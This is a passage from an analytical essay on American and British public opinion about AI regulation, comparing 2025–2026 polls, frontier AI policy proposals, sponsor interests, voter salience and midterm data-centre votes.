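CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that, in a May survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds of Americans thought US government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided. Yet *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that 65 per cent of adult citizens surveyed a few weeks earlier thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This view was held by 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent of citizens thought the government had done too much.

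The AI company Anthropic paid for the largest survey to ask about both regulation and trust (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Seventy-one per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but much smaller shares trusted various institutions to make decisions about AI.

| Institution | Trust it to make decisions about AI (per cent) |
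|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43 |
| Federal government | 20 |
| International bodies | 20 |
| State and local government | 19 |
| AI companies | 15 |

At least 51 per cent of respondents must therefore have wanted the government involved without trusting the federal government to decide (71 − 20). They may expect a bad regulator to be better than none, just as people who distrust the police may still want a law against burglary. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with little trust in their government supported regulation about as much as people with a lot, which fits this explanation.

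Distrust affects which regulator people want. Experts had more than twice as much support as any government body. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 84 per cent of respondents worried that the UK government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. An independent regulator only partly addresses that worry, because ministers usually appoint its head and set its budget.

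The state also uses AI, and only 40 per cent of UK adults trust the public sector to do so responsibly, according to polling for the innovation charity Nesta described in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025). In the 2024 survey, 39 per cent of people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57 per cent of Black respondents. For them, a government with more power over AI might be part of the problem, and a power to stop harmful products would be most useful if it also applied to the police.

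The demand for government control also depends on the alternative. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, American voters were divided over whether Congress should take control of AI development or the technology industry should monitor its own creations. That is hard to reconcile with 15 per cent trusting AI companies, unless many voters were influenced by their dislike of politicians in Congress. "Take control of AI development" also suggests running the industry, which goes well beyond regulating it.

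Support is weaker than even the 71 per cent suggests. When Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight particular areas, majorities favoured more than a minimal role only in privacy (56 per cent) and child safety (52 per cent). By contrast, when Rutgers asked adults about regulation in general in summer 2026, 59 per cent said that AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

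### Proposals for the most advanced systems

Several proposals made in 2026 would give outsiders some information about, or influence over, the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework comes closest to what the British public asked for. It would require independent safety testing of frontier models and give the government authority to block or recall dangerous deployments. Anthropic presents the framework alongside its own survey results and treats it as relevant to them.

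In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking in such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company can learn much more than officials who read its reports. But without legal backing, they can only advise the company to stop, and the company can remove them.

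Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could satisfy part of the public's wish for independent checks, but because the accord is voluntary, it does not give anyone the power to take a product off the market. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, though not overwhelmingly.

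None of the polls described here asked about embedded evaluators or the accord. The closest question came from Anthropic, which let people pick three measures to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Forty-seven per cent picked legal liability for harm, 44 per cent safety ahead of growth, 29 per cent independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 per cent slower development for the sake of safety. Liability, the most popular measure, takes effect after the harm. It needs no new regulator and no advance judgement about which systems are dangerous, but it is of little use if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

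### Who cites the polls, and for what

The Ada Lovelace Institute has used its polls to criticise the British government. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. There was still no bill in December 2025, when Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the institute's new poll appeared a day after the government had effectively dismissed such a bill. Parker, an associate director at the institute, called the result a "severe misalignment" between the government's priorities and the public's.

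British governments have also cited polls. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), then a government body, said that its focus groups and a poll of 4,120 adults had helped inform that year's white paper on AI regulation. The white paper left AI to existing regulators and initially proposed no new law, at a time when 62 per cent of the public said laws would make them more comfortable. Ministers can consult the public sincerely and still weigh its wishes against investment, but almost any policy could be described as "informed by" public opinion.

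Others treat the same unease as an obstacle to adoption. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* is subtitled "Building public trust to accelerate AI adoption". The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the report, *New report calls for decisive government action*, includes the argument that governments have a legitimate role in "building healthy public attitudes" as well as in making AI safe. On this view, a worried public needs reassurance and better experiences of AI, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute would say that it needs a regulator. Polls showing that people are worried cannot establish which response they would be right to accept.

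American campaigners and companies have interests of their own. Anthropic sells AI, and before publishing its survey, it had proposed rules that the results seemed to support. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has ties to Public First, a network of political fundraising groups that backs stricter rules. A rival network, Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes such rules. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's figures against other surveys. The figures are reasonably consistent with university surveys by Annenberg and Rutgers, which also found majorities for more or stricter regulation. Anthropic would also have little reason to invent the finding that only 15 per cent of people trust companies like it.

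Sponsors influence poll results more easily by choosing the questions than by changing the count. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by the Rainey Center, a policy group, reports that 81 per cent of American voters consider it essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters who care about only one of these issues would agree, and few people would say that a candidate should have no plan.

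### Few people vote on it

In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent of American voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3 per cent ranked it second, while 46 per cent ranked the cost of living first or second. AI also got 1 per cent in Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts. Only 6 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in the November midterm elections.

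This affects how much pressure public opinion puts on legislators. A senator who ignores the 65 per cent who want more regulation loses none of their votes if they all choose candidates based on prices. Outside AI, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 issues across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). Policy matched the majority view only about half the time, but more often on issues the public paid attention to.

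Voters who do care about AI may also not know which party to reward. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. Opinion on AI regulation is still divided by party. In the Annenberg survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Trump. Annenberg describes opinion on the issue as relatively unpolarised because that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey.

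AI mattered more in the midterms than those polls had suggested, mainly because of the data centres that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, who could rate several factors as major, but were not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community.

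Some winners claimed a mandate. Miller and colleagues quote Greg Casar, chair of the progressive caucus in Congress, saying that the new Democratic House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's fundraising groups lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

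The losses are poor evidence of that, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. In South Carolina, a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who was already in trouble and might have lost in a Democratic year whatever voters thought about AI. Both networks had largely stayed out of most general elections. The exit polls are another reason for doubt, because most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

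Local votes are better evidence, because people voted on the question itself. The great majority of places that voted on measures to restrict data centres approved them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. The objection is fair, though Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. Cato also criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for citing the results in support of a national ban, since people who vote against a data centre in their own town are not voting on what other towns should do.

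These votes gave residents a form of local institutional control, similar to what participants in Belfast and Southampton wanted. But people also object to data centres because of their noise and their use of water and electricity. Residents of a town that rejects a data centre can still use the same chatbots as before, running on servers elsewhere.

### A mandate or a weak opinion

Those who see a mandate can point to similar results across surveys. A research institute that favours regulation, two universities and an AI company all found majorities for government involvement or stricter rules, and the preference for safety held in six of seven countries when respondents were forced to choose. The British figure for laws rose by 10 percentage points in two years. On this view, the issue's low salience should make governments ashamed of their inaction, because they are relying on voters being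 preoccupied with other issues.

Sceptics can reply that many respondents had barely thought about the subject before being surveyed. Only 18 per cent of people in the 2024 British survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, yet 59 per cent were concerned about it. In Annenberg's *AI Topline* (2026), 33 per cent were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. A preference of 60 to 40 for safety is also much weaker than 89 per cent agreement that nothing should go on sale until somebody has proved it safe.

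Both sides are partly right. Public opinion seems firm on whether public authorities should be able to step in, because the answers hardly depend on who asks or how. It seems weak on who should step in and how strictly, since those answers change with the wording and many people have no answer. Concern about AI can also be reasonable even when people know little about it. Someone who has just learned that software may judge her claim for benefits can reasonably want somebody to check that software without having studied it herself.

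Pollsters could measure the firmness of these views more directly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes an American survey that included opposing versions of some statements, such as support for and opposition to "government regulation that slows down AI development". If many people agree with both versions, their agreement is weak evidence of what they think. Pollsters could also ask about a regulator who is sometimes wrong. For example, they could tell respondents that a power to stop products early would prevent one serious accident but delay five useful products by a year, and then vary the numbers.

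Legislators sometimes act on an issue before many voters consider it a priority. California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act in a year when 1 per cent of American voters named AI as the biggest issue. Union leaders had campaigned for the bill, and legislators removed workers' right to sue before passing it. Wide public support probably made the bill easier to defend, but the groups that negotiated it had more influence over what it required.
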